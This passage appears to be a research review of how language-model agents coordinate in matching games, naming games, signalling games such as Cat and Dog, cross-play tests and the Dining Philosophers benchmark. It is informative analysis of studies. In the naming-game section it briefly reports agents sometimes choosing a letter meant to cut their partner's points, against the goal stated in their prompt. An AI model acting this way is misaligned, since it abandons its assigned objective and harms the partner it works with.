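They also tested whether models and people would match each other, by drawing 50 answers from a combined pool of people and GPT-oss-120B. In Nottingham, the combined pool's "coordinate" score was 0.87 below the score for people alone, and the culture prompt narrowed this gap to 0.49. In Amsterdam, the prompt narrowed the gap from 0.54 to 0.09. So the prompt makes the model's choices more like people's, though a considerable difference remains in Nottingham.

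### Habit and reasoning about a partner

Two agents can match without either thinking about the other. If both like chocolate best, both choose chocolate. An agent that reasons about its partner would give up its own favourite when it expects the partner to choose something else. The payoff for matching is the same either way, so a single matching score can't show whether the agents reasoned about each other or just had the same favourite.

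Comparing "pick" with "coordinate" gives some indication of whether players choose differently because of a partner. People hardly agree when they pick, since their tastes differ. When they have to match, their score rises by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, so the partner clearly affects their choices. The Llama models' scores rise by only 0.22 and 0.29, and the Qwen models' by 0.15 in both cities. Most of the models' agreement was already present under "pick", when they had not been asked to match. On the question about prizes, the models matched slightly more often under "pick" (2.80) than under "coordinate" (2.71).

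Agents built on the same model can still benefit from a shared habit, and that may be enough if one developer controls every agent in a system. But the habit does not help them coordinate with a partner that has different habits. The paper's other experiments do not test this, because the players' interests partly conflict in its bargaining game, and in its search-and-rescue task a model predicts where a missing hiker is, with no partner to match.

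### Conventions that form through repetition

Agents that play many rounds can settle on an option through experience, as people do in conversation, even if none stands out at the start. In a repeated reference game, a speaker describes one image from a set and a listener has to identify it. People who play together develop their own expressions for the images. *Talk Less, Interact Better* (2024) adapts this game to models that process both text and images. It examines whether the models' language changes during the game, and distinguishes such change from merely continuing a pattern in the prompt.

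In the naming game, agents only choose a name, with no description. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran it with populations of language-model agents in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), which appeared in *Science Advances* in 2025.

The standard population had 24 agents. At each step, the software picked two of them at random, and each chose one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent's prompt listed its last five meetings, with both players' choices and points. The software shuffled the list of letters for every agent at every meeting, so agents could not coordinate by choosing the first letter listed.

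Each meeting is therefore a matching game with a shared payoff. The population as a whole has no shared payoff, because an agent earns nothing when two others match and no reward depends on everyone using the same letter. The prompt described a 100-round game between Player 1 and Player 2 and did not mention a population, so an agent had good reason to think it was always meeting the same partner.

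With all four models tested (three generations of Llama, plus Claude 3.5 Sonnet), the agents nevertheless all ended up giving the same letter. This took about 15 population rounds, a unit of time that grows with the number of agents, with three of the models, and longer with Llama 2, the oldest. Agents also reached agreement in populations of up to 200 and with lists of up to 26 letters.

Agents need little skill to settle on the same choice. Flint Ashery and colleagues examined the second choices of Llama 3.1 agents that had only two letters to choose from. After a match, an agent repeated its letter 99.4% of the time. After a mismatch, it switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time. If every agent follows such a rule, the population can drift to a single letter without any agent considering what its partner knows or intends. Success rose along much the same curve in a classic mathematical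 model of the naming game, in which agents follow simple fixed rules.

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) replaces live model calls with choice policies extracted from four language models. Each policy takes an agent's recent results and returns its next word. According to the paper, the policies closely reproduce the behaviour of the real models. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) also moves away from random meetings, placing 16 agents in fixed networks where each has only three neighbours.

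The answer format may also have favoured simple rules. Flint Ashery and colleagues prompted agents to think step by step but to state their choice before their reason. They chose this order so that an agent's own wording would not affect its decision. The experiment therefore shows little about what the same models would do if they could reason first.

### A preference that no single agent had

If all the letters are equally good, populations should settle on each equally often over many repetitions, but they settled on some far more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. Sometimes the cause was an ordinary focal point. For example, when agents could choose from the whole alphabet, populations always settled on "A", which most agents already chose in their first round.

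In other cases the agents had no measurable preference at the start. With only Q and M to choose from, Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 first rounds, which is within the range of chance. The share was 48.7% in the second round and 56.3% in the third.

The imbalance appeared once agents had a history of mixed results. An agent that failed twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, returned to M 84.8% of the time. An agent that failed twice by playing Q and then M returned to Q only 45.1% of the time. These figures would be equal if the model treated the letters as interchangeable. Each return to M makes M slightly more common, so later agents encounter it more often, and the difference grows until M takes over.

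A test of single agents with empty memories would have missed this. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) notes that no theory yet connects the randomness of individual answers to the behaviour of a whole population, so researchers have to run the population to see which convention it adopts.

The favoured letter was also harder to displace. Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter to populations that had already agreed on one. With Llama 3, about 2% of the population was enough to overturn the weaker convention, or one agent in a population of 48. With Llama 2, overturning the stronger convention took 67%. Populations of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter even when no such agents were added.

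According to the supplement, agents sometimes chose a letter they expected would lose points, in order to reduce their partner's total. Both players always receive the same payoff, so such an agent loses just as many points and is not pursuing the goal stated in its prompt. The supplement does not report how often this happened, but it must have been rare by the end of the runs, when nearly every meeting was a match.

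### Did the models already know the answer?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, dispute that these conventions emerged spontaneously. They described the game to 14 language models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled any known theory. Most models' responses identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many also predicted that the game would converge. The conventions may therefore reflect descriptions of such experiments in the models' training data. Barrie and Törnberg also object that, after a match, the simulation's code limits an agent's options to the word that worked, which would make repetition trivial.

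In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend the narrowing rule as a standard part of the naming game. They argue that it can explain why two agents stick to a word, but not how the many pairs that first settled on different words all end up using the same one. When they asked the models whether the prompt described one opponent or a whole population, every answer was one opponent. An agent that followed the models' advice and kept its first successful word permanently would make it harder for the population to agree.

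The reply is strongest on the choice of letter, because an agent can know that coordination games converge without knowing whether to choose Q or M. That knowledge also doesn't explain why a population would give up one working convention for another. The reply is weaker on why agents agree at all, since a habit of repeating what worked and copying the partner after a failure would be enough to produce agreement, and the models could easily have picked up that habit from text about such games.

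The origin of the habit matters less when the question is whether agents can coordinate. A person who uses what they have read about coordination games to match a partner is still coordinating. The objection is mainly a reason not to treat these populations as a model of how human conventions arise.

### When agents must not all do the same

Similarity between agents helps in matching games but hinders them in the group guessing game, on which Ramesh and colleagues tested their Hanabi-trained model. Each agent submits a whole number without seeing the others', and the sum has to equal a hidden target. Suppose the target is 73 and ten identical agents each guess 5, for a sum of 50. They learn that the sum is too low, and all raise their guess to 10. The sum is now 100, which is too high, so they all lower their guess again. As long as they all guess the same number, the sum is a multiple of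 ten and can't be 73, so some agents have to keep their guess while others change theirs.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents that were told only "too high" or "too low" after each round and did not know how many others were playing. The game awards no points in the usual sense, but the whole group reaches the target or fails together.

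In preliminary tests with 7,150 groups of 3 to 15 agents, each extra agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%. Raising the temperature (which controls how random a model's answers are) from 0 to 1 increased the odds by about 50%. This fits the example above, because randomness makes identical agents act differently.

In the main experiment, Riedl compared three prompts, with 200 groups each. The first contained only the rules, the second gave each agent a personality and background, and the third did the same but also told agents to think about what the others might do. He measured how well the current guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error. They predicted it with the third prompt but hardly at all with the first two. Agents given the third prompt also took on more distinct and stable roles.

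However, the groups did not succeed significantly more often. Riedl reports that the third prompt helped indirectly by improving coordination, but the confidence interval for this effect just includes zero. The evidence that asking GPT-4.1 agents to consider each other changed their behaviour is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improved their results. In repeat tests, Llama 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the reasoning model Qwen3 did succeed more often with the second and third prompts. Qwen3 agents sometimes got stuck in endless reasoning as they tried to fit their own search strategy to the confusing feedback.

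*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared language models with human groups in the same game. The model groups had the same sizes and targets as 18 human sessions, which ranged from 2 to 17 players. Each session had ten games of at most 15 rounds, and the agents kept a record of all earlier rounds and games. Players learned only the direction of the error in half of the games and its exact size in the other half.

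The table gives the average number of rounds needed, with unsolved games counted as 15. The model shown, DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoned before answering.

| Group size and feedback | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 players, direction only | 9.29 | 6.65 |
| 2–3 players, exact error | 4.34 | 5.02 |
| 4–7 players, direction only | 10.84 | 10.48 |
| 4–7 players, exact error | 8.72 | 8.40 |
| 10–17 players, direction only | 12.85 | 12.60 |
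| 10–17 players, exact error | 11.05 | 12.00 |

Maini and colleagues conclude that models generally did worse than people, which holds for many of the model and prompt combinations they tested. But DeepSeek-V3.1 needed fewer rounds than people in four of the six rows, and every model beat people in small groups that knew only the direction. Most of the differences between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people are small compared with the variation between sessions, and only four sessions had ten or more players.

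People and models differed more in their behaviour than in their results. People improved by about 0.9 rounds per game with directional feedback and 0.6 with exact feedback, while most models did not improve. People also learned to let others do the adjusting. In the large groups with exact feedback, 19% of people kept the same number for an entire game, compared with 4% in the small groups, while no language-model agent ever did so.

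Models also overreacted. When a group's sum was 10 too high, people together lowered it by about 7.7 on average, and models by about 13.9. That overshoot would still shrink the error each round (from 10 to −3.9, then to 1.5), so the average alone can't explain why some groups kept swinging around the target. Constant switching is probably part of the reason, because when 17 agents each change their number by 1 in the same direction, the sum moves by 17.

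Simple remedies did not work. Mixing different models made groups more varied but no more successful, and in small groups, telling agents to develop consistent roles made most models slower. Training had more effect. Maini and colleagues rewarded a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for keeping its previous number when it gave a sensible reason. The model almost never kept its number before training and nearly always did by the end. Groups often solved the most games partway through training, when agents sometimes kept their numbers and sometimes changed them.

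## When each agent arrives with its own convention

Identical agents struggle in the group guessing game because they all react the same way. Agents from different developers can struggle for the opposite reason: each may follow a sensible convention that the others don't share. Earlier tests showed little sign of this. GPT-4-turbo roughly kept its Hanabi score with unfamiliar partners, and Ramesh and colleagues' mixed Hanabi teams scored between their members' self-play scores. But Hanabi hints also have literal content, so two players can do fairly well without sharing any convention.

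Hayler and colleagues looked for the problem in much smaller games, most of which involve little besides coordination. They explained cross-play to the models and told them to aim for a high cross-play score, so a code that worked only with their own copies would not meet the stated goal.

### A cat, a dog and a lamp

The main example is the Cat and Dog game, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues introduced in *Off-Belief Learning* (2021). A wall separates Alice and Bob. Alice's side holds either a cat or a dog, with equal probability, and Bob's task is to name it. Alice moves first. She can end the game, give up some of the payoff to remove the wall, turn on a lamp on Bob's side, or leave the lamp off. Bob can then name an animal or bail and take a small guaranteed payoff. Both players receive the same total.

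| Alice | Bob | Shared payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the game | Does not move | 1 |
| Removes the wall | Names the animal he sees | −5 + 10 = 5 |
| Uses the lamp | Names the right animal | 10 |
| Uses the lamp | Names the wrong animal | −10 |
| Uses the lamp | Bails | 0.5 |

The lamp is free, but it tells Bob something only if he knows Alice's code. "On means cat" and "on means dog" work equally well. If Bob reads the signal correctly with probability *p* and always guesses, signalling is worth

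10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

Removing the wall is worth 5, so signalling is better only if 20*p* − 10 > 5, or *p* > 3/4. Alice has to believe that more than three in four of her possible partners use her code. If they are equally likely to use either code, *p* is 1/2 and signalling is worth 0 on average.

If Bob has no idea which code Alice uses, a guess is worth 0, so he should bail for 0.5. That makes the lamp a poor choice for Alice even if Bob is careful. Without an agreed code, she should remove the wall, although this earns only half of what two agents with a shared code could get.

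### Two codes that seem natural

Hayler and colleagues first tested text agents, which call the model for every action. In one printed game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini observed that it had no inherent reason to prefer either code and that removing the wall was very safe. It still tried for 10 points, reasoning that an action usually goes with the first option, so a lit lamp should mean "cat". GPT-5.2 decided that by "natural convention" a lit lamp meant "dog", as a kind of warning. It did not consider bailing, and the pair lost 10 points.

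Gemini 3 Pro always used the same code, so it did well with its own copy. Other models had no consistent code. When Hayler and colleagues prompted each model 100 times from the same position, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the lamp on whether they saw a cat or a dog, so Bob could not use the lamp to work out which animal they had seen. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 points with its own copy, and 53% of its games ended at 0 or below.

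One plausible reason is that a text agent playing Alice sees only one animal. If it sees a cat, it decides that a lit lamp will mean "cat", and if it sees a dog, it decides that a lit lamp will mean "dog". Each decision looks reasonable by itself, but a code has to cover both cases.

Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe policy. As Alice, they removed the wall, and as Bob, they bailed if they saw only the lamp. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which has roughly 1 trillion parameters, did much worse.

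More reasoning did not reliably help either. GPT-5 mini's average fell from 3.23 with low reasoning effort to 0.86 with high effort. Hayler and colleagues found that longer reasoning made smaller models more likely to imagine a shared convention. They report the same pattern for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its averages (1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 at low, medium and high effort) are close enough that the differences could be due to chance.

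Three newer models also played Alice, and in these tests more reasoning was associated with more caution. The table shows how often each model removed the wall.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

Only Claude Opus 5 changed dramatically. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2, which did so about 75% of the time. Google's newer models removed it more often than their older ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro played Alice in 20 games with four partners and scored 5 each time, which is possible only if it removed the wall in every game.

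### Playing with a copy

Signalling can make sense if the partner is a copy. If a model always defaults to the same code, its copy will probably read the lamp correctly, so *p* is close to 1 and the signal is worth nearly 10 points. To test whether models could use this, Hayler and colleagues told them in the prompt that both players were identical instances of the same model.

GPT-5.2 then removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. It turned the lamp on almost every time, whichever animal it saw, giving up a guaranteed 5 points for a signal that carried no information. When Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think saw a dog, they removed the wall only about half the time, down from more than 95%. As Bob, they also guessed more often. The models acted as if they could rely on sharing a code with their copies, but they had no consistent code.

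Knowing that the partner is a copy can sometimes help. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models this in one-shot games without communication. In two-player games, they report gains over the Nash equilibria, the standard prediction for players who choose separately. Performance dropped substantially in teams of four or more interchangeable agents, particularly when the agents had more actions to choose from.

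### Programs that fit only their own partner

Code agents write one program for both Alice and Bob before play begins. The program must specify what Alice does with a cat and what she does with a dog, so a code agent, unlike a text agent, cannot overlook either case. In self-play, the programs averaged 9.75 out of 10.

Hayler and colleagues then paired Alice from one program with Bob from another. They used programs written by GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The table gives average scores over all five models.

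| Game | Same program in both roles | Separate programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 96.33 | 76.19 | 25.49 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 |
| Narrow Tunnel | −11.47 | −24.20 | −21.83 |

In Cat and Dog, pairs of programs written by different models scored 10.51 points below the maximum of 10. Programs paired with copies of themselves fell only 0.25 points short. The other 10.26 points were lost by changing the partner, so clashing codes caused nearly the whole loss.

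Some models wrote programs that failed to coordinate even with each other. Claude Opus 4.5's programs averaged 9.17 in self-play but −7.50 when paired with the model's other programs. GPT-5.2's programs coordinated almost perfectly with each other but averaged −3.03 with those of other models. The figures for separate programs by one model are rough because they come from only three pairings per model.

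In Ad-Hoc Conventions, the players repeat a version of Cat and Dog for ten rounds, with coloured levers instead of animals and shapes instead of the lamp. This gives them time to learn each other's conventions. Revealing the right lever in every round would guarantee 50 points, but programs written by different models averaged about half that.

Narrow Tunnel is based on a video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each hesitating so that the other could go through. Two players start at opposite ends of a tunnel and have to swap places, but the middle has room for only one. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program in which the player heading right waits, while GPT-5.2's program has that player go first. If Claude's player heads right and GPT's heads left, both wait. If Claude's player heads left and GPT's heads right, both try to enter the middle at once and neither can move.

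Changing partners can also help. In Permuted Levers, two players have ten rounds to match on one of five levers. They see each other's choices, but the levers are numbered differently for each player, so they can't rely on picking the same number. Claude Opus 4.5's programs averaged 2.27 out of 10 in self-play but 9.18 with other programs by the same model. Two players who both copy each other's last choice keep swapping levers, so one has to stay put while the other moves. The second score is probably higher because two different programs react differently, much as varied agents do better in the group guessing game.

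### When the wording supplies the convention

Renaming the options or translating the rules leaves the payoffs in Cat and Dog unchanged, so a model that reasoned only from payoffs would play the same way. Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red and a blue light. GPT models then removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often. Qwen3-14B ended the game for 1 point more often, especially when the rules were in German.

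Code agents often tried to derive a code from the order of the words, which seems objective, but the words can be ordered in more than one way. Hayler and colleagues report that agents often paired "cat" with "on", treating each as the first of its pair. Strict alphabetical order pairs "cat" with "off" instead, because "off" comes before "on". Other agents treated off and on as 0 and 1, which also pairs "cat" with "off". In German, the alphabetical order of the animals is reversed, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

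The same thing happened in Ad-Hoc Conventions. Grok 4.1 Fast followed the order of the options in the prompt and paired "square" with "blue", while Gemini 3 Pro sorted the words alphabetically and paired "circle" with "blue". Each model predicted that other models would find the same solution it had.

Word order can also help, as two versions of Tiny Hanabi show. Each player holds card 1 or card 2. The first player plays A, B or C, and the second sees this and responds with A, B or C. If both always play B, they get a safe 8 points. In the original game, the only code that earns 10 points every time is to play C with card 1 and A with card 2. Some models found it, but others preferred a code that matched the order of letters and numbers. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, chose A for card 1 and B for card 2, called this natural and memorable, and expected an average of 9 points.

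In the second version, Hayler and colleagues changed the payoffs so that using A for card 1 and C for card 2 also earns 10 points every time. The average score between different models' programs rose from 6.48 to 9.53, because the obvious order of the letters now led to one of the best codes, even though having two equally good codes should in theory make coordination harder. An agent that ignored the labels would have taken the safe 8 points.

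Models sometimes ignore the obvious meaning of a signal. In the Hint-Guess game, a hinter shows one of its own cards to indicate which of the guesser's cards is the target. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to indicate the card 1C and showed its own 1C. The guesser, Grok 4.1 Fast, sorted both hands, found that 1C was second in the hinter's hand, and chose the second card in its own, 2A. Text agents rarely made such mistakes and did about as well as people. Code agents did poorly because they kept inventing codes like this one.

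### How common the failures are

An average score can hide serious failures. In Tiny Hanabi, a pair that gets 10 points in 80% of games and 0 in the rest averages 8, the same as a pair that always plays safe. Hayler and colleagues therefore set a threshold for each game and count any score at or below it as a coordination failure.

By this measure, Hayler and colleagues report high failure rates for Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 as text agents in seven of nine games, ranging from 4% to 53%. They consider even the lower rates too high because the games are so simple. All of these failures happened in self-play, so the models had trouble even when they played with copies of themselves. Both models did well in the other two games, Narrow Tunnel and Permuted Levers. Hayler and colleagues leave one of the seven games out of their main analysis because it has no solution that a careful stranger could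 work out.

The same kind of failure appears in the reduced, one-life version of Hanabi. In one game, the yellow 1 was already on the table. GPT-5.2 held a second yellow 1, now useless, which an earlier hint had marked as a 1, and a newer red 1, which was playable. Gemini 3 Pro gave a hint about 1s, which marked both cards. Gemini used this hint to signal that GPT-5.2 should play the red 1, since the yellow one had already been marked.

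GPT-5.2 followed what human players call the Good Touch Principle, which is to give hints only about cards the team will eventually play. It concluded that both 1s were playable, played the older one and lost the team's only life. Either convention would have worked if both players had followed it.

A model may have signalled in Cat and Dog because it misjudged how its partner would read the lamp, which would be a weakness in theory of mind, or because it did not notice that no code had been agreed. Hayler and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not separate these causes, and they think both contributed.

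Gemini's reasoning in the printed game does not fit either explanation neatly. Gemini wrote that the code was arbitrary and that it could not be sure of its partner, but it signalled anyway. Hayler and colleagues also observed that models were strongly averse to giving up the 5 points to remove the wall. Asking each model how likely its partner is to share its code could help separate the causes. A model that answered 50% and still used the lamp would have estimated the probability well but made a poor decision.

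### Other-play and off-belief learning

Reinforcement-learning researchers had already looked for training methods that avoid arbitrary codes. In other-play, which Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020, an agent trains with a partner that follows the same policy but may have some labels swapped. The method uses only swaps that leave the game itself unchanged. If φ stands for such a relabelling, other-play looks for the policies π₁ and π₂ that maximize

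the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ

In Cat and Dog, swapping "on" and "off" does not change the payoffs. A partner with randomly swapped labels misreads any lamp code half the time, so signalling averages 0 and the agent learns to remove the wall. In the ten-lever game, the same method teaches the agent to choose the single 0.9 lever.

In Hanabi, players can swap the colours without changing the game. When Hu and colleagues added other-play to the Simplified Action Decoder, cross-play scores rose from 2.52 to 15.32, while self-play stayed at about 24. Their best version reached 22.07 in cross-play. They also had 20 members of a board game club play one game with an other-play agent and one with an agent trained by ordinary self-play. The teams averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

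Other-play does not remove every arbitrary convention. One agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that still works after the colours are swapped. Other-play can also leave several equally good but incompatible policies. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) add a tie-breaking rule and prove that the result is optimal for a formal version of the problem. But they conclude that the formal version misses the aim of zero-shot coordination, which was to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

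Off-belief learning changes how an agent interprets what its partner has already done. At its first level, the agent assumes that all past actions were random but that everyone will act sensibly from now on. In Cat and Dog, the reasoning goes like this:

- Bob sees that the lamp is on. A random Alice is equally likely to turn it on for a cat and for a dog, so the probability of a cat is still 1/2. A guess is worth 0, and Bob bails for 0.5.
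- Alice knows that Bob will read the lamp this way. The lamp is therefore worth 0.5 to her, ending the game is worth 1, and removing the wall is worth 5, because Bob will name the animal he sees.

If Alice assumed that future moves were random as well as past ones, she would think Bob might name the wrong animal even after seeing it, and she would do best to end the game for 1 point. Hu and colleagues separately trained ten agents with off-belief learning and ten with ordinary self-play. Every pairing of off-belief agents scored 5, while about half the self-play pairings scored 10 and the rest scored −10.

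Later levels restore some interpretation of a partner's actions. A level-2 agent interprets past actions as if a level-1 agent had taken them, so it treats them as attempts to share useful facts. The next table gives scores in two-player Hanabi, including games with an agent trained to imitate human players.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
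| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level-1 agents score nearly 21 points with no conventions at all. This helps explain why Ramesh and colleagues' mixed teams did not collapse.

Off-belief learning does not solve the two-lever game. Both agents choose at the same time, so neither has a past action to reinterpret, and separately trained agents may still settle on different levers.

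### A shared text of principles

Other-play and off-belief learning assume that developers can agree in advance on a general training method, but not on a policy for a particular game. Hayler and colleagues apply the same idea to language models. They propose that developers agree on a short text about coordination in general, called a coordination-friendly definition, and add it to their agents' prompts.

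The hand-written text instructs an agent to check each action it considers and avoid it if it relies on a signalling code that the agent could replace with an equivalent one, or on a division of roles that the players could reverse. This is close to a verbal version of other-play.

With this text, models consistently removed the wall in Cat and Dog. In one test, each of four models played Alice with all four as Bob, five games per pairing, and all 80 games scored 5. Without the text, the pairings averaged 3.3. When worked examples of good coordination from three other games replaced the text, the average was 4.3, and individual pairings ranged from −1 to 7. The text made play much more reliable, although the averages are not far apart.

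Cat and Dog is an easy test for this text, since the lamp is almost exactly the kind of code the text warns against. The result shows that models can apply the rule when someone gives it to them. In the reduced Hanabi, where clashing conventions are harder to recognize, the text did not raise scores.

It also changed code agents' programs in Cat and Dog, and their average score with programs by different models rose from −0.51 to 4.46. Hayler and colleagues report little benefit in most other games, because the programs often failed in situations they weren't written to handle. Some of the failure rates reported for this comparison must be wrong. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's separate programs all scored 5 in Cat and Dog with the text, but the table gives them a failure rate of 83%.

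Hayler and colleagues used an automatic search to find a better text. It started with five candidates and ran for 20 steps. At each step, GPT-5.4 edited a promising candidate by adding, removing or rewriting a principle. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote separate programs for Cat and Dog and for a game called Brittle Bridge, and a critic revised them to fit the new text. The search kept the text if the revised programs coordinated well with each other.

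The winning text is about a third as long as the hand-written one. It tells agents to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations, and to avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. Grok 4.1 Fast did better as a text agent with it than with the hand-written version, although the search had used only code agents. Programs written by different models also coordinated slightly better with it. It did not improve coordination between separate programs by the same model when that model was not Grok, nor did it improve scores in the reduced Hanabi.

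### When caution costs points

An agent that avoids every arbitrary code also avoids useful ones. The next table shows how the hand-written text affected text agents in self-play.

| Game and model | Score without the text | Score with it | Failures without | Failures with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.80 | 50.00 | 4% | 0% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, GPT-5.2 | 82.71 | 50.00 | 16% | 0% |
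| Tiny Hanabi, Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.38 | 8.22 | 23% | 5% |
| Tiny Hanabi, GPT-5.2 | 8.92 | 7.64 | 10% | 18% |
| Brittle Bridge, Grok 4.1 Fast | −149.69 | −15.86 | 14% | 30% |

In Ad-Hoc Conventions, the agents revealed the right lever in all ten rounds. They never failed, but preventing failures that had happened in 4% of games cut Grok 4.1 Fast's score by nearly half. Hayler and colleagues call this under-coordination and prefer it to relying on codes that can fail badly.

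Caution looks better with unfamiliar partners. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, the text raised the average score of different models' programs from 25 to 36, though always revealing would have earned 50. How much caution is worthwhile therefore depends on whether the agent is likely to meet a copy of itself or an unfamiliar agent.

In Brittle Bridge, two players have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn, with a penalty of 1,000 points. With the text, Grok 4.1 Fast's average score improved greatly because it avoided collapses. But its failure rate doubled, because each player often waited for the other to go first while the pair lost a point every turn.

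Agents that play repeatedly can sometimes form a code at little risk. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a program that does this in a harder version of Ad-Hoc Conventions, where Alice presses buttons without knowing which shape Bob will see. Alice uses a fixed code from the start. In the first round, Bob bails for 0.5 points instead of guessing the code, then sees which lever was right. He can then read Alice's signals and earn 10 points in each of the other nine rounds, for a total of 90.5. Text agents given the hand-written principles averaged just under 50 in this version. Hayler and colleagues note that off-belief learning would have the same weakness, because an agent that treats its partner's past actions as random cannot learn a code from them.

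## Dividing work, timing actions and keeping promises in longer tasks

In Narrow Tunnel, two players who each wait for the other never get through. Agents in longer tasks face choices like this repeatedly. They also have to agree on who does which part of the work and in what order, and then do what they said they would. Talking sometimes helps with all of this, but in two large studies, most pairs of agents that could talk freely did worse than a single agent given the same work.

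### Five philosophers and five forks

In the Dining Philosophers, a puzzle about bad timing that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra posed in the 1960s, five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. Each philosopher needs the forks on both sides to eat. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) fills the seats with five copies of one language model. At each step, a philosopher can grab the left fork, grab the right fork, put down what it holds, or wait. A philosopher that gets both forks eats and then returns them.

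If all five act at the same time, they can block one another like this:

1. All the forks are free. The copies have the same prompt and the same options, so each grabs the fork on its left.
2. Each philosopher now holds one fork, and its neighbour holds the other fork it needs.
3. If they all wait, nobody eats. If they all put their forks down and start again in the same way, they end up in the same position.

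This standstill is a deadlock. Grabbing the left fork is a reasonable first move, and it fails only because everyone does it at once. Hasan and BusiReddyGari count a deadlock as soon as no fork is free and no philosopher holds two, so their figures may include groups that could still have recovered.

| Model in all five seats | Deadlocks when all act at once | Deadlocks when they take turns |
|---|---|---|
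| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random actions | 13% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 20 or 30 games. When all the philosophers acted at once, no model avoided deadlock more often than random play, probably because random players seldom make the same move together. Claude Opus 4.5 also failed in most of the games where philosophers took turns because its philosophers kept waiting, although being able to see what the previous philosopher did should help.

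The figures for taking turns conflict with the paper's definition of deadlock, which also includes any game that reaches 30 steps before every philosopher has eaten enough. Gemini's groups averaged 0.057 meals per step, or fewer than two meals in 30 steps, so most of the five philosophers had usually not eaten at all. Nearly all of Gemini's games should therefore count as deadlocks, but the paper reports none.

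### Which protocols prevent deadlock

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then kept Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model for every philosopher, had them all act at once, and changed one factor at a time.

| Change | Deadlocks |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% |
| Prompt to think about what the others will do | 5% |
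| Prompt to vary when to grab a fork | 0% |
| Prompt that sets a grabbing order by seat number | 0% |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% |

In a single round, all the philosophers send their messages at the same time. They may all announce that they will take the left fork, and then have to act before they can agree on anything else. More rounds let them revise their plans. With three rounds, Gemini's agents did what they had announced about 76% of the time, which was enough to prevent deadlock in all 20 games.

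Agents can follow the seat-number rule without exchanging messages. Philosophers with even numbers grab the right fork first, and those with odd numbers grab the left. Philosophers 2 and 3 therefore reach for the same fork, as do 4 and 5, so the group picks up only three forks. At the next step, two philosophers can each pick up a second fork and eat. Telling the agents to vary their timing also prevented deadlock, but groups ate only 0.28 meals per step, compared with 0.73 under the seat-number rule.

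The effect of group size is harder to explain. Hasan and BusiReddyGari argue that with ten philosophers, the blocked position is one of many possible ones. But if each philosopher chose independently and five of them blocked one another at the first step 90% of the time, ten would do so 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. The actual figure was 10%, so agents in the larger group must have behaved differently, or games must have unfolded differently after the first step.

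Under the same protocol, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of games and Gemini in 90%, so Hasan and BusiReddyGari go too far in concluding that the protocol, and not the model's capability, determines whether agents coordinate. However, the experiments with prompts show that Gemini could make the necessary moves once it had a rule, so its failures were not simply incompetence. Context length is also an unlikely cause, since the games had only 30 short steps. The study has no solo baseline, and success is only partly shared. A deadlock stops everyone from eating, but each agent sees its own hunger and meal count and might put those first.

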